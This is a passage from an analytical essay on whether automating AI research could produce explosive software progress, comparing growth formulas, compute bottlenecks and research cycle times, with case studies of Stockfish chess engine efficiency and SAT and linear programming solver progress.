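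The history of AI research gives a stronger argument against a very negative ρ. According to one critic of the formula, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and human labour by three or four. That makes compute about ten thousand times as abundant relative to labour as it was in 2012. If the two had equal weight then and ρ were −0.4, compute should now receive under 3 per cent of research spending. At OpenAI it receives well over half. Davidson called the argument compelling and raised his estimate of ρ. But the argument works only if raw compute is the input that matters. If the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, their number has changed much less, and one would expect spending on compute to rise. The same ambiguity affects Whitfill and Wu's two regressions.

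Davidson bases his own range for ρ mostly on a judgement about how much abundant labour could speed up software progress. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed it up less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than 30-fold. He then works out which values of ρ would allow larger speed-ups. Taking compute bottlenecks into account, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

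*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of fixed hardware. In its model, better technology in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. In a simulation with fully automated software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, growth becomes singular within six years, meaning that it goes to infinity at a finite date. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This answers the objection over a period of years, in which companies can build more chips, but a surge that multiplies AI labour a thousandfold in a few months would still be limited to roughly the chips that exist when it begins.

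## The view that past data cannot choose between formulas

Formulas with constant exponents, efficiency limits or compute bottlenecks give very different forecasts for a surge of AI labour. Most of them look the same under steady growth, so a decade of such data is not enough to show which is right.

Suppose research effort and software efficiency have both tripled every year, as in the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. Equal growth rates mean that r is one, so λ must equal β, but they don't determine the value of either exponent. Setting (λ, β) to (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.25, 0.25) reproduces this past exactly, once the constant θ is set to match today's pace. If effort then rose a thousandfold overnight, the pace of progress would be multiplied by 1,000 with the first pair, about 32 with the second and about 5.6 with the third.

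Real data are less regular, but the same problem appears. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the American economy from 1948 to 2014, the best fit had a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.42, with a standard error of about 2.5. They then refitted the law to 100 resampled versions of the data. In the runs where λ was positive, the ratio r had a median of 0.25 and a standard error of only 0.06. But within one standard error of the best fit, λ ranges from 0.51 to 2.15, and over that range a thousandfold surge in research input multiplies the pace of progress by between 34 and 2.8 million. In six of the 100 runs λ was negative, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress.

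Forecasters who need a value for λ therefore have to assume one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, assumes a λ of 0.75 and pairs it with a β of 2.4. Bloom and colleagues had set λ to 1 and found a β of 3.1, so the ratio of λ to β is almost the same in both.

The ratio is enough to answer some questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* asks whether progress would accelerate with human research labour held fixed. λ and β drop out of its estimates, leaving only growth rates. But those rates must come from a period when human labour was growing and AI supplied little of the research, because steady growth with fixed labour is possible only exactly at the threshold. If the ratio carries over from that period, it can show which side of the threshold a feedback loop lies on, but not how fast the loop would run. Estimating the speed requires episodes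 in which research effort departed suddenly from its trend, such as wartime crash programmes.

### Seven projections from one past

The table below uses seven formulas to extrapolate from the same past, in which everything tripled every year. In all seven, r was one before the surge. On the day of the surge, AI labour raises research labour a thousandfold. After that, the stock of chips is fixed, and the AI workforce grows in proportion to A.

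The rows differ in these assumptions:

- The three rows with only λ and β treat research effort as a single quantity, so AI labour can stand in for everything else, including compute for experiments.
- The three rows with a substitution parameter ρ count compute as a separate input with the same weight as labour. They hold it at its level on the day of the surge, and set λ and β to one. If labour and compute both tripled yearly in the past, total effort tripled whatever the value of ρ, so the past cannot reveal ρ either.
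- The row with an efficiency limit uses λ = β = 0.5 and multiplies the growth rate by 1 − A/A_max, where A_max is 100 times today's A. Today that factor is 0.99, and it was even closer to one in the past, so the limit has left almost no trace in the data.

| Formula | Pace on the day of the surge (before = 1) | After 3 doublings of A | After 6 doublings of A | Time for 6 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
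| λ = β = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| λ = β = 0.5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 44 days |
| λ = β = 0.25 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8 months |
| Fixed compute, ρ = 0 | 32 | 11 | 4.0 | 5 months |
| Fixed compute, ρ = −0.2 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 3.4 years |
| Fixed compute, ρ = −0.4 | 4.9 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 10.6 years |
| Efficiency limit, λ = β = 0.5 | 32 | 29 | 12 | 54 days |

Six doublings would have taken 3.8 years at the old pace. The formulas project times from a day and a half to more than a decade, although they all fit the past data equally well, or within 1 per cent in the case of the efficiency limit.

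The initial jump is a poor guide to what follows. Three of the formulas start at 32 times the old pace. After six doublings, one is still at that pace, one has slowed to 12 times because the limit is near, and one has slowed to four times because compute has become scarce. With ρ = −0.4, progress is already slower after three doublings than it was before the surge. Even with a thousand times as many researchers, progress slows because compute, which used to triple every year, has stopped growing, and new ideas keep getting harder to find.

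The low figures for fixed compute also depend on the assumption that experiments will keep needing the same amount of compute. If each gain in software proportionally reduces the compute that experiments need, as Davidson argues, the pace stays at about 10 with ρ = −0.2 and at 4.9 with ρ = −0.4. Six doublings then take about four months with ρ = −0.2 and about nine months with ρ = −0.4. The path for ρ = −0.4 is close to the one for λ = β = 0.25, so a severe shortage of compute could produce nearly the same result as a lot of duplicated work.

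The spread also narrows if the workforce stays at a thousand times its old size instead of growing with A. If λ equals β and today's A is one, progress runs at (1,000/A)^λ times its old pace. It slows to that old pace once software has improved a thousandfold, whichever pair of exponents is right. This takes 0.9 years with λ = 1, 1.8 years with λ = 0.5 and 3.0 years with λ = 0.25. The starting speeds differ by a factor of almost 180, but the total times differ by a factor of little more than three. For a one-off surge, knowing r is therefore quite useful even if λ is unknown, because r determines how far software improves before progress slows to its old pace, while λ determines how soon that happens.

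Past data on capability can also fail to distinguish between two formulas. Analysts usually treat an AI system's capability as software efficiency (A) times training compute (T), or A × T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better software helps only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit it. They offer it because Gundlach and colleagues found that software gains have been larger at large scale, which the usual formula cannot represent. If A has never exceeded T, the two formulas give the same capability for every year on record. But if A has just caught up with T, and software then improves a thousandfold on fixed hardware, the usual formula implies a thousandfold increase in capability, while the alternative implies no increase.

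Steady growth counts against some formulas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions one in which ideas never get harder to find, but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In a field with 1,000 researchers, a thousandfold increase would only double the rate of progress. But if the field had reached 1,000 researchers by tripling every year, the formula implies that progress sped up by about 90 per cent over the previous three years. Good data would show whether it had, but current estimates of software progress are probably too imprecise.

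### Faster than exponential, but without a finite date

Under the Jones law with a closed loop, if growth accelerates at all, it reaches infinity at a finite date. Many forecasts rely on this property. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that it comes from the choice of a power law and does not hold in general.

Let f(A) be the amount by which A rises per unit of time when A is at a given level. The time needed to climb from A₀ to A₁ is then

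time = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

A small increase dA takes time dA/f(A), and the integral adds up these times. Growth is singular if f(A) stays positive and the total time stays finite as A₁ goes to infinity. For the simple loop, f(A) is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), so the total is finite whenever λ exceeds β.

If f(A) = A × log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A), which has no upper bound, so A grows as the exponential of an exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time. If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = A × (log A)², A does reach infinity in finite time.

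Ord suggests how such a formula might arise. If there are A AI researchers, each might contribute in proportion to log A, because each gets a little help from the others' results. He admits that the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push a field out of it. His practical warning is more robust. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many readers of the economic literature would expect a singularity. But if that pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which accelerates forever without reaching a singularity.

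### The time each research cycle takes

The range becomes much wider once research takes place in rounds. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time has a lower bound above zero, only a finite number of rounds can take place in a finite time. Each round adds a finite amount to A, however large, so A cannot reach infinity in that time and growth cannot be singular.

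Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time is infinite and the condition fails. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite and the condition holds. Growth is then singular as long as the gains add up to infinity, which they can do even if they shrink from round to round.

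The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that AI systems take over doubling computer speed, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Eth and Davidson's example, in which every training run takes 90 per cent as long as the last, also meets the condition. Neither they nor Ord expects the shortening to continue indefinitely.

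Ord's examples of cycle lengths range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. He thinks the very short cycles would soon stop producing gains if nothing else improved. He finds it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, settle into a much faster exponential once the cycle can shrink no further, and finally level off near some limit. This assumes that each cycle multiplies A by about the same factor.

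A minimum cycle time would also change the seven projections, and the fastest most of all. Suppose that improvements found in one month can help research only from the next month on. The table lists the time needed for a thousandfold gain.

| Formula | Continuous progress | Monthly cycles |
|---|---|---|
| λ = β = 1 | 2.3 days | 2 months |
| λ = β = 0.5 | 73 days | 6 months |
| λ = β = 0.25 | 13.5 months | 17 months |

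The gap between the fastest and slowest path shrinks from nearly 180-fold to less than ninefold. Even the two-month figure is hard to believe, because it requires a 93-fold improvement in the first cycle, before any of the new software is in use. But unlike λ, cycle length can be observed now, and Ord reasonably suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the growth equation. He measures capability by the average fall, on a log scale, in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. A small improvement raises later research productivity, but only part of that gain survives testing and deployment. The improvement also moves the field on to harder problems. Burtsev divides the surviving gain by the increase in difficulty. A small head start grows from one development cycle to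 the next if this ratio is above one and fades if it is below one.

More researchers or chips speed up progress in this model without changing that ratio. However many are added, a head start cannot grow at a rate above ln(R)/τ a year, where R is the ratio and τ is the delay in years. If R is 1.4 and the delay is six months, the limit is 0.67, so the head start at most roughly doubles every year. This limit applies to the acceleration that comes from the loop. Overall progress can be faster, because more research raises the underlying pace.

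Burtsev's simulations again show how little a common starting point determines. He keeps the initial capability, the six-month delay and the underlying research productivity the same, and varies only the gain from AI to later research. He also marks two levels of capability, one halfway to the limit and one four-fifths of the way, to stand for human-level and superhuman AI. Without any gain, the second level follows the first after 72 years. With a gain of 0.5, the interval is 53 years, with a gain of 3 it is 12 years, and with a gain of 15 it is less than six months. Burtsev says that no direct estimates constrain the gain, and he does not offer the dates as forecasts. (He chose the underlying productivity so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with surveys of experts.)

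### Which measure of progress

Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the units. Ord's example is the Elo chess rating, which is a logarithm of the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved by a roughly steady number of Elo points a year. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Taking logarithms does not affect whether growth is singular, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. The choice of measure matters more when one measure has a maximum and the other does not. For example, if a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its reliability reaches its maximum of 100 per cent on the same day that the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, behaves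 somewhat like the time between mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind tested, but it could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at original work.

Software efficiency avoids part of this problem, because halving the compute needed for a fixed result means the same thing at every level. For other measures, Erdil and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to use a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential should pick the version that would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did. This rule makes the Jones law usable, but it also builds the law's central assumption into the data.

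### What measurements over a limited range can settle

Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the formula. Whether the integral is finite depends on how f(A) behaves all the way to infinity, and faster growth in one range can offset slow growth in another. He still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and low ones as some evidence against it.

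This is mathematically correct, but it matters to few forecasters. The time needed for the next thousandfold gain depends only on f(A) between today's level of A and a thousand times that level.

Two formulas can give similar growth for years even if only one of them ever reaches infinity. Suppose that AI systems already do all the research and that A is tripling every year. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, which gives an r of 1.4, the growth rate rises as A^0.2 and the formula reaches infinity in 4.6 years. A version of Ord's A × log A with the same growth rate today, rising equally fast at first, never reaches infinity. Yet the next thousandfold gain takes 3.4 years under the first formula and 3.9 years under the second, compared with 6.3 years if growth stayed constant. When the first formula reaches infinity, the second has produced a 5,400-fold gain.

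These two formulas would be hard to tell apart using past measurements. When A was a tenth of its present level, the growth rate would have been 63 per cent of today's under one and 54 per cent under the other. But a forecaster interested in a thousandfold gain has little need to tell them apart. An error of 0.1 in the exponent of 0.2 matters more, since the gain could then take anywhere from 2.7 to 4.5 years. Cunningham and colleagues take a similar view. They expect the strength of the feedback to change as software improves, but note that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration "would be notable".

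However, these measurements have to come from a loop that is already running. Researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/β from data on human research, while f(A) in the loop also depends on λ, on compute and on how AI researchers differ from people. Once AI did the research, useful evidence could arrive quickly. In the table of seven projections, progress starts at 5.6 times the old pace under the formula with λ = β = 0.25 and at 4.9 times under the formula with ρ = −0.4. After one doubling, which takes six weeks under the first formula and about ten under the second, the pace is still 5.6 times the old one under the first but has fallen to 2.5 times under the second. Even rough estimates of progress might be enough to detect this more than twofold difference, if researchers could make them within weeks.

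Measurements at a single company could still be misleading, because companies learn from one another. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above his threshold even when none of them is above it alone. If each of two laboratories reproduces 70 per cent of a head start through its own research and gains another 40 per cent from the other laboratory's research, the combined figure is 110 per cent.

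Local measurements also cannot rule out a limit that lies just ahead. In the table, the path with an efficiency limit is only 8 per cent slower after three doublings than the same formula without one, and the two reach that point in almost the same time. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first three doublings to ten would predict a thousandfold gain in about ten weeks, although software on the limited path can never improve more than a hundredfold.

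## Chess engines

The record for Stockfish, a free chess program, is long enough to try to test whether returns stay steady while software improves a hundredfold. A record of only a few doublings cannot show this. Epoch AI gives its Stockfish estimate more weight than its estimates for vision or reinforcement learning because the data on effort and results are much more detailed. The chess data also measure the computing needed to run the software, the kind of efficiency that matters for the feedback loop.

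### How Stockfish improves

Developers test proposed changes using a system called Fishtest. Volunteers' computers download the changed program and the current one, play the two against each other, and send back the results. Most of the games are very fast. In the standard first test, each side has 10 seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move. A change that passes gets a second test with six times as much thinking time.

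The results are in Elo, the rating scale for playing strength. A program that leads by D points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 per cent.

Single changes are worth far less than that, so testing one takes a great many games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains how Fishtest reduces the number needed. The programs play games in pairs, and Fishtest compares two hypotheses as the results come in, for instance that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. The test stops once the results favour one hypothesis by about 19 to 1. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453* (2026) records a typical case, a change that multiplies some of the program's stored move statistics by three quarters whenever it starts searching for a move. In 115,520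 fast games, the new version won 30,164 and lost 29,735, a lead of about 1.3 Elo. It led by about 2.0 Elo in 63,672 slower games.

Because a test ends when the results look good, accepted changes tend to look slightly better than they are. The developers therefore also play new versions against an old release in fixed-length matches. In August 2020, each match had 40,000 games, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Erdil and colleagues took their ratings from these matches.

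### The estimate

A faster program searches further ahead and plays better, so every gain in Elo has an equivalent in computing time. Project figures reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) put a speed-up of 1 per cent at 2.10 Elo in fast games and 1.43 Elo in slower ones. Erdil and colleagues use a constant that matches the second figure, on the advice of a major contributor to Stockfish:

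rise in A = e^(Elo gain ÷ 143)

A gain of 99 Elo therefore counts as one doubling of software efficiency, and the January 2026 change reduced the computing needed by about 1.4 per cent. Research effort is measured by the number of tests that Fishtest completes per day, averaged over a month, which rightly includes tests of failed ideas.

The data include 255 measurements of strength from 2013 to 2024. Tests grew by 0.23 a year and efficiency by 0.55. The efficiency rate is consistent with the Stockfish team's claim that the program gained about 80 Elo a year from 2016 to 2021, since 80 ÷ 143 is 0.56. Over the whole period, effort rose roughly tenfold and efficiency more than a hundredfold.

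The fit gives λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β = 0.48 (standard error 0.07). Their ratio, r, is 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which is just over one standard error below the threshold of one. Epoch AI calls this only weak evidence against a runaway improvement in AI software.

Dividing the two growth rates gives 2.4 instead. The formula for yearly changes in the pace of progress explains the gap:

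s = 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55 ≈ −0.17

These exponents imply that the growth rate of efficiency fell by about 16 per cent a year, so the plain ratio is far too high. Because λ is so low and growth in tests was so slow, closing half of the distance to balanced growth would take nearly eight years, which makes a decade of chess data too short for the simple method.

Unlike most series, this one gives some information about λ by itself, because the number of tests did not rise in step with efficiency. The hypothesis that tests have no effect on progress fits the data poorly (p = 0.004). However, Erdil and colleagues warn that people may put more work into an engine when progress looks promising, so some of the correlation may come from progress affecting effort.

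The study fitted one pair of exponents to the whole period and did not estimate r separately for early and late years, so the fit cannot show whether r changed. The closest check is a forecast test, in which the law was fitted to the first 80 per cent of the data and used to predict the rest. It made the later data about 16 times as likely as a version in which effort has no effect. Effort evidently continued to matter, but r could have changed considerably without altering that result much.

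### The neural network of 2020

A chess engine searches millions of possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish used to compute these scores with hand-written rules. On 6 August 2020, the Stockfish team added a small neural network, known as NNUE, to compute them. If returns are constant, NNUE should be a lucky draw that raises A and makes later ideas harder to find. If it opened a new field of research, returns should have stayed higher for years.

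The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the releases before and after. The table shows the yearly gains in these ratings for three lengths of thinking time.

| Period | Elo per year, short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 to January 2020 | 38 | 48 | 22 |
| January to September 2020 | 269 | 168 | 144 |
| September 2020 to October 2021 | 106 | 79 | 66 |
| October 2021 to January 2026 | 25 | 11 | 14 |

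The jump added 168 Elo in short games and 105 in long ones. If the index's games resemble Fishtest's, both gains amount to a bit more than a doubling of efficiency, or about 16 months of normal progress for Stockfish. For about a year afterwards, Stockfish still improved much faster than it had before the jump, partly because the developers redesigned the network and trained it on more data. Progress then became slower than in 2018 and 2019.

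Progress per test is harder to track, because Erdil and colleagues report only the average growth in tests. If tests grew by 0.23 a year throughout, progress per test was three to five times as high during the jump as in the two years before, and from late 2021 it was about a fifth of the earlier level in short games and a thirteenth in long ones.

A constant β accounts for some of that fall. Given the fitted exponents and the conversion for each type of game, yearly progress after October 2021 should have been about two thirds of its pace in 2018 and 2019. It was 64 per cent of that pace in short games, close to the prediction, but only 24 per cent in long games. The short games therefore suggest one jump followed by the old returns, while the long games suggest that returns have fallen.

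The developers' own tests show better results than either. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 46 Elo for version 17 over version 16, NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) gives up to 46 for version 18 over version 17, and NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) gives up to 44 for the next release over version 18. These gains total 136 Elo in a little over three years, or 43 a year. Version 11, the last full release before the network, gained 50 Elo in 14 months, or 44 a year. However, the recent figures are best cases, and the games start from deliberately unbalanced openings that make draws less common. Even if the pace is unchanged, sustaining it takes several times as many tests as before, unless the number of tests has stopped growing.

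The jump also shows the risk of forecasting from smooth data, because the previous seven years of frequent measurements contained almost no sign that such a jump was possible. To fit it, Erdil and colleagues had to let random progress include rare, very large gains. They deliberately put 2020 in the first 80 per cent of the data, because a model fitted only to earlier years has nearly bell-shaped noise and fails to predict the jump caused by the network.

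### Elo near perfect play

The slowdown in long games may have more to do with the Elo scale than with research. Two programs that hardly ever make a losing mistake will draw most of their games, even if one understands chess much better. Longer thinking time makes mistakes rarer, so ratings should be closest together in long games. In a forum discussion, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported that each doubling of computing adds fewer points as play improves, but that the decline is much smaller if draws are left out.

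Erdil and colleagues used a single conversion for the whole decade. The project's figures are meant for speed-ups below about 5 per cent, but the improvement to be converted is more than a hundredfold. If a doubling was worth 99 Elo in 2013 and much less in 2023, the method misses some of the later gains in efficiency. Progress then appears to slow more than it did, which makes the estimate of β too high and the estimate of r too low.

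The estimate of r depends on how many Elo points are assumed to equal one doubling, even if that number is constant. Halving it doubles r, because the same rise in Elo then contains twice as many doublings. The project's figure for fast games implies 146 Elo per doubling and an r of 0.56. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a forum user estimated the value of a doubling for Komodo, another engine, at 90 Elo when it started from 3 seconds a move and 70 Elo when it started from 30. Those values would give Stockfish an r of 0.91 and 1.17, respectively. An r of one requires 82 Elo per doubling, which is well inside this range. The published standard error of 0.15 does not include uncertainty about the number of Elo points per doubling.

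Measuring computing time directly would be better than using Elo. The Stockfish team says that upgrading from version 14 to version 17 lets users analyse games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality. The releases are 3.2 years apart, so efficiency grew by at least 0.56 natural-log units a year, as fast as the average for 2013 to 2024, with no sign of a slowdown. The index's ratings for the same two versions imply only a 1.5- to 1.7-fold gain.

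The discrepancy is large. If the sixfold figure is right and typical, and tests kept growing by 0.23 a year, Stockfish has been close to balanced growth and its r is nearer to 2.4 than to 0.83. One approximate figure from a release announcement is not enough to overturn a fit to 255 measurements. But it is the only one of these figures that measures what A is supposed to represent, and anyone with the old versions and a fast computer could check it.

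### What a count of tests leaves out

The measure of effort also has problems, but most of them make the estimate of r too high. Much of the work since 2020 has gone into training networks, which a count of tests misses. The Chess Programming Wiki credits version 14 to a new network design, a training program that runs on GPUs, and billions of positions supplied by Leela Chess Zero, a separate chess project. If total effort has grown twice as fast on a log scale as the number of tests, r is half as large, about 0.41.

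Tests also vary in size. The forum thread *Stockfish* lists a change from May 2025 that passed its first test after 31,648 games and its second after 177,720. The developers have also changed the two gains that a test must distinguish between. For fast games, these were −0.5 and 1.5 points in figures reposted in 2023, and 0 and 2 points in 2026. The same number of tests may therefore involve more games, or stricter criteria, in one year than in another.

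A more basic difficulty is that each test combines a person's idea with a good deal of donated computing, and both have grown. According to the Stockfish team, by version 16, in 2023, Fishtest could spread its work over tens of thousands of processor cores. The fitted λ describes what happens when ideas and computing expand together, not what would happen if AI developers submitted a thousand times as many ideas while the donated computing stayed the same. Most of those ideas would wait in Fishtest's queue, unless the AI developers could discard the bad ones without playing any games.

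### A thousandfold more tests

Effort on Fishtest grew tenfold, which is between three and four doublings. A thousandfold increase would be about ten doublings, and at a growth rate of 0.23 a year it would take Fishtest 30 years.

If the law held anyway, with computing growing along with ideas, a thousandfold rise in tests would speed up progress by 1000^0.39, or about 15-fold. One standard error either way gives 9- to 26-fold. That range is far narrower than the one from the data on the American economy, so chess at least gives a usable value for λ. But the range reflects only the noise in the fit, not the risk that an exponent estimated over three or four doublings won't hold for another six or seven, as developers would increasingly be testing the same ideas or changes that interfere with one another.

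If tests stayed at the new level, Stockfish would become about 300 times as efficient before progress fell back to its old pace. On the fixed conversion, that is another 815 Elo. Stockfish 18 is already rated 3,665 in the index's very long games, so the gain would take it to 4,480. In the thread *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos guessed that at around 3,700 to 3,800 on another rating list, Komodo would draw every game against itself and extra computing would add nothing. The two lists may not share a scale, but 4,480 is far above his guess. Efficiency might still improve 300-fold, in that Stockfish could play equally well on far weaker machines, but the ratings from which Erdil and colleagues estimated r could hardly show it.

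## Solvers for logic and linear programming

The Stockfish data cover one program over about eleven years. Data on software for two standard mathematical problems cover a longer period and, like the chess data, measure the computing needed to run a program.

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be met. Suppose a clinic is planning a shift. Ana or Ben must work, Ana and Carl cannot both work, and if Ben works, Carl must work too. A shift with only Ana meets all three conditions. If the clinic adds that Carl must work and Ben must not, no shift meets all five. Three people allow only eight possible shifts, but a hundred people allow about 10^30, so a solver has to rule out most combinations without checking them one by one.

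Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. Suppose a workshop has 10 planks and 14 hours of labour. A chair takes one plank and one hour and earns $30, and a table takes one plank and two hours and earns $40. The best plan is six chairs and four tables, which earns $340. Real problems can have millions of quantities to choose. If some must be whole numbers, the problem is called a mixed-integer program, which is usually much harder because the solver has to search through combinations, as in SAT.

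### A race between old and new solvers

Solvers and computers improved at the same time, so faster solving alone does not show how much the software contributed. To separate the two effects, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 test problems.

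| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, using the best one for each problem | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, using the best one for each problem | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, while the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. When the best solver in each group was used for each problem, both groups solved 124. Two decades of better software therefore improved results about as much as two decades of better hardware.

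The new solvers also gained more from the new computer. They solved 41 more problems than the old solvers on the 1999 machine and 111 more on the 2019 machine. MapleSat19, which won a solver contest in 2019, solved only 77 problems on the old computer, and Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. The test set may exaggerate the difference, since it probably has more medium-difficulty problems than very easy or very hard ones. But some software progress seems to consist of making use of better chips. Ho and colleagues mention a similar pattern in linear programming between 1985 and 1995, when faster computers made more advanced algorithms practical. Epoch AI considers this dependence on hardware a reason to doubt that software could keep improving rapidly on a fixed set of chips.

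### Linear programming since 2001

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new commercial solvers on the same modern computer. For each problem, it used the fastest of three solvers from around 2001 and the fastest of up to five recent ones. The new solvers were about nine times as fast on the 56 linear programs that both groups could solve within a day, and about 50 times as fast on 105 mixed-integer programs.

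Unchanged code ran about 20 times as fast on the modern computer as on an 870 MHz Pentium III, which gives the hardware gain. By this measure, software contributed less than hardware in linear programming and more in mixed-integer programming. This result is more modest than the claim in a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

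The ninefold gain in linear programming partly reflects the better choice of algorithms that users now have. Koch and colleagues note that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster at all.

The averages also leave out the problems on which software improved most. In a standard test set of 240 mixed-integer programs, there were 149 that none of the old solvers could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. More computing would not have helped the old solvers much, because only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours. Software efficiency is hard to define for the 149 problems, since nobody knows how much computing the old solvers would have needed. By contrast, the old and new solvers both took two seconds on a problem called nw04.

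### Estimates of returns

Erdil and colleagues applied their single-data-point method to both fields, again measuring effort by the number of authors. The median r is 3.5 for SAT, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.3 to 6.9, and 1.1 for linear programming, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.1. Dividing the growth rates gives 4.2 for SAT and 1.5 for linear programming, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 0.083 a year in SAT and 0.073 a year in linear programming, in natural logarithms as elsewhere.

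The SAT estimate is less certain than its interval suggests because nobody measured the software growth rate it relies on. Erdil and colleagues started from the finding that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. They assumed that hardware had doubled in efficiency every two years, in line with Moore's law, and gave software the same rate. This compounds to a gain of about 1,400-fold between 1997 and 2018. But the solvers in the race ran one step at a time and could not use all the extra transistors. Judging by the 20-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured, and allowing for different clock speeds, the 2019 computer was probably 20 to 40 times as fast as the 1999 one. If software improved only that much, the ratio falls from 4.2 to about 2, which is still above one.

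The linear programming figure is based on a measured ninefold gain. The 50-fold gain for mixed-integer programs implies an r of 2.7 if the number of researchers working on them grew at the same rate as the number of linear programming authors.

The author counts are a doubtful measure of effort in both cases. They miss engineers at solver companies who do not publish, and they include theorists whose work may never speed up a solver. For example, the ellipsoid method for linear programming has a theoretical guarantee on its running time, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no version of it has performed satisfactorily in practice.

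As with the estimate for chips, one average growth rate cannot show whether r changed, even with perfect counts. If the ninefold gain came evenly over 20 years, the ratio was 1.5 throughout. If it all came in the first ten years, the ratio was 3 in that decade and zero in the next. Both average 1.5, so detecting a change requires comparing different periods.

### Slowdowns and jumps

Progress in linear programming algorithms has slowed. Koch and colleagues cite a finding by Robert Bixby, a developer of the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, that the algorithms became about a thousand times as fast between 1987 and 2001. They have become nine times as fast since then, so the growth rate fell from 0.49 a year to 0.11. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports another of Bixby's comparisons, in which algorithms for one type of linear program became 3,300 times as fast by 2004 but hardly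 any faster between 2004 and 2011.

If authors increased by 0.073 a year throughout, dividing the growth rates suggests that r fell from almost 7 to 1.5. But the Jones law can produce the same slowdown without any change in r. Between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one, efficiency rose about 95-fold and effort 3.3-fold, while the pace of progress fell to 22 per cent of its earlier level. The law then requires

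ln 0.22 = λ × ln 3.3 − β × ln 95

The estimate of r is 1.7 with λ = 1 (where β is 0.59), 1.1 with λ = 0.5, and 0.7 with λ = 0.3. So r may have fallen substantially, or it may have been constant at a value above or below one. If it was constant, linear programming improved faster in the 1990s than its research effort could sustain, then slowed as the remaining ideas became harder to find.

Mixed-integer programming has a less regular history. Koch and colleagues summarise several earlier comparisons, which the table sets beside their own:

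| Period | Solvers compared | Average speed-up | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 68-fold | 0.26 |
| 1997–2002 | CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 12-fold | 0.50 |
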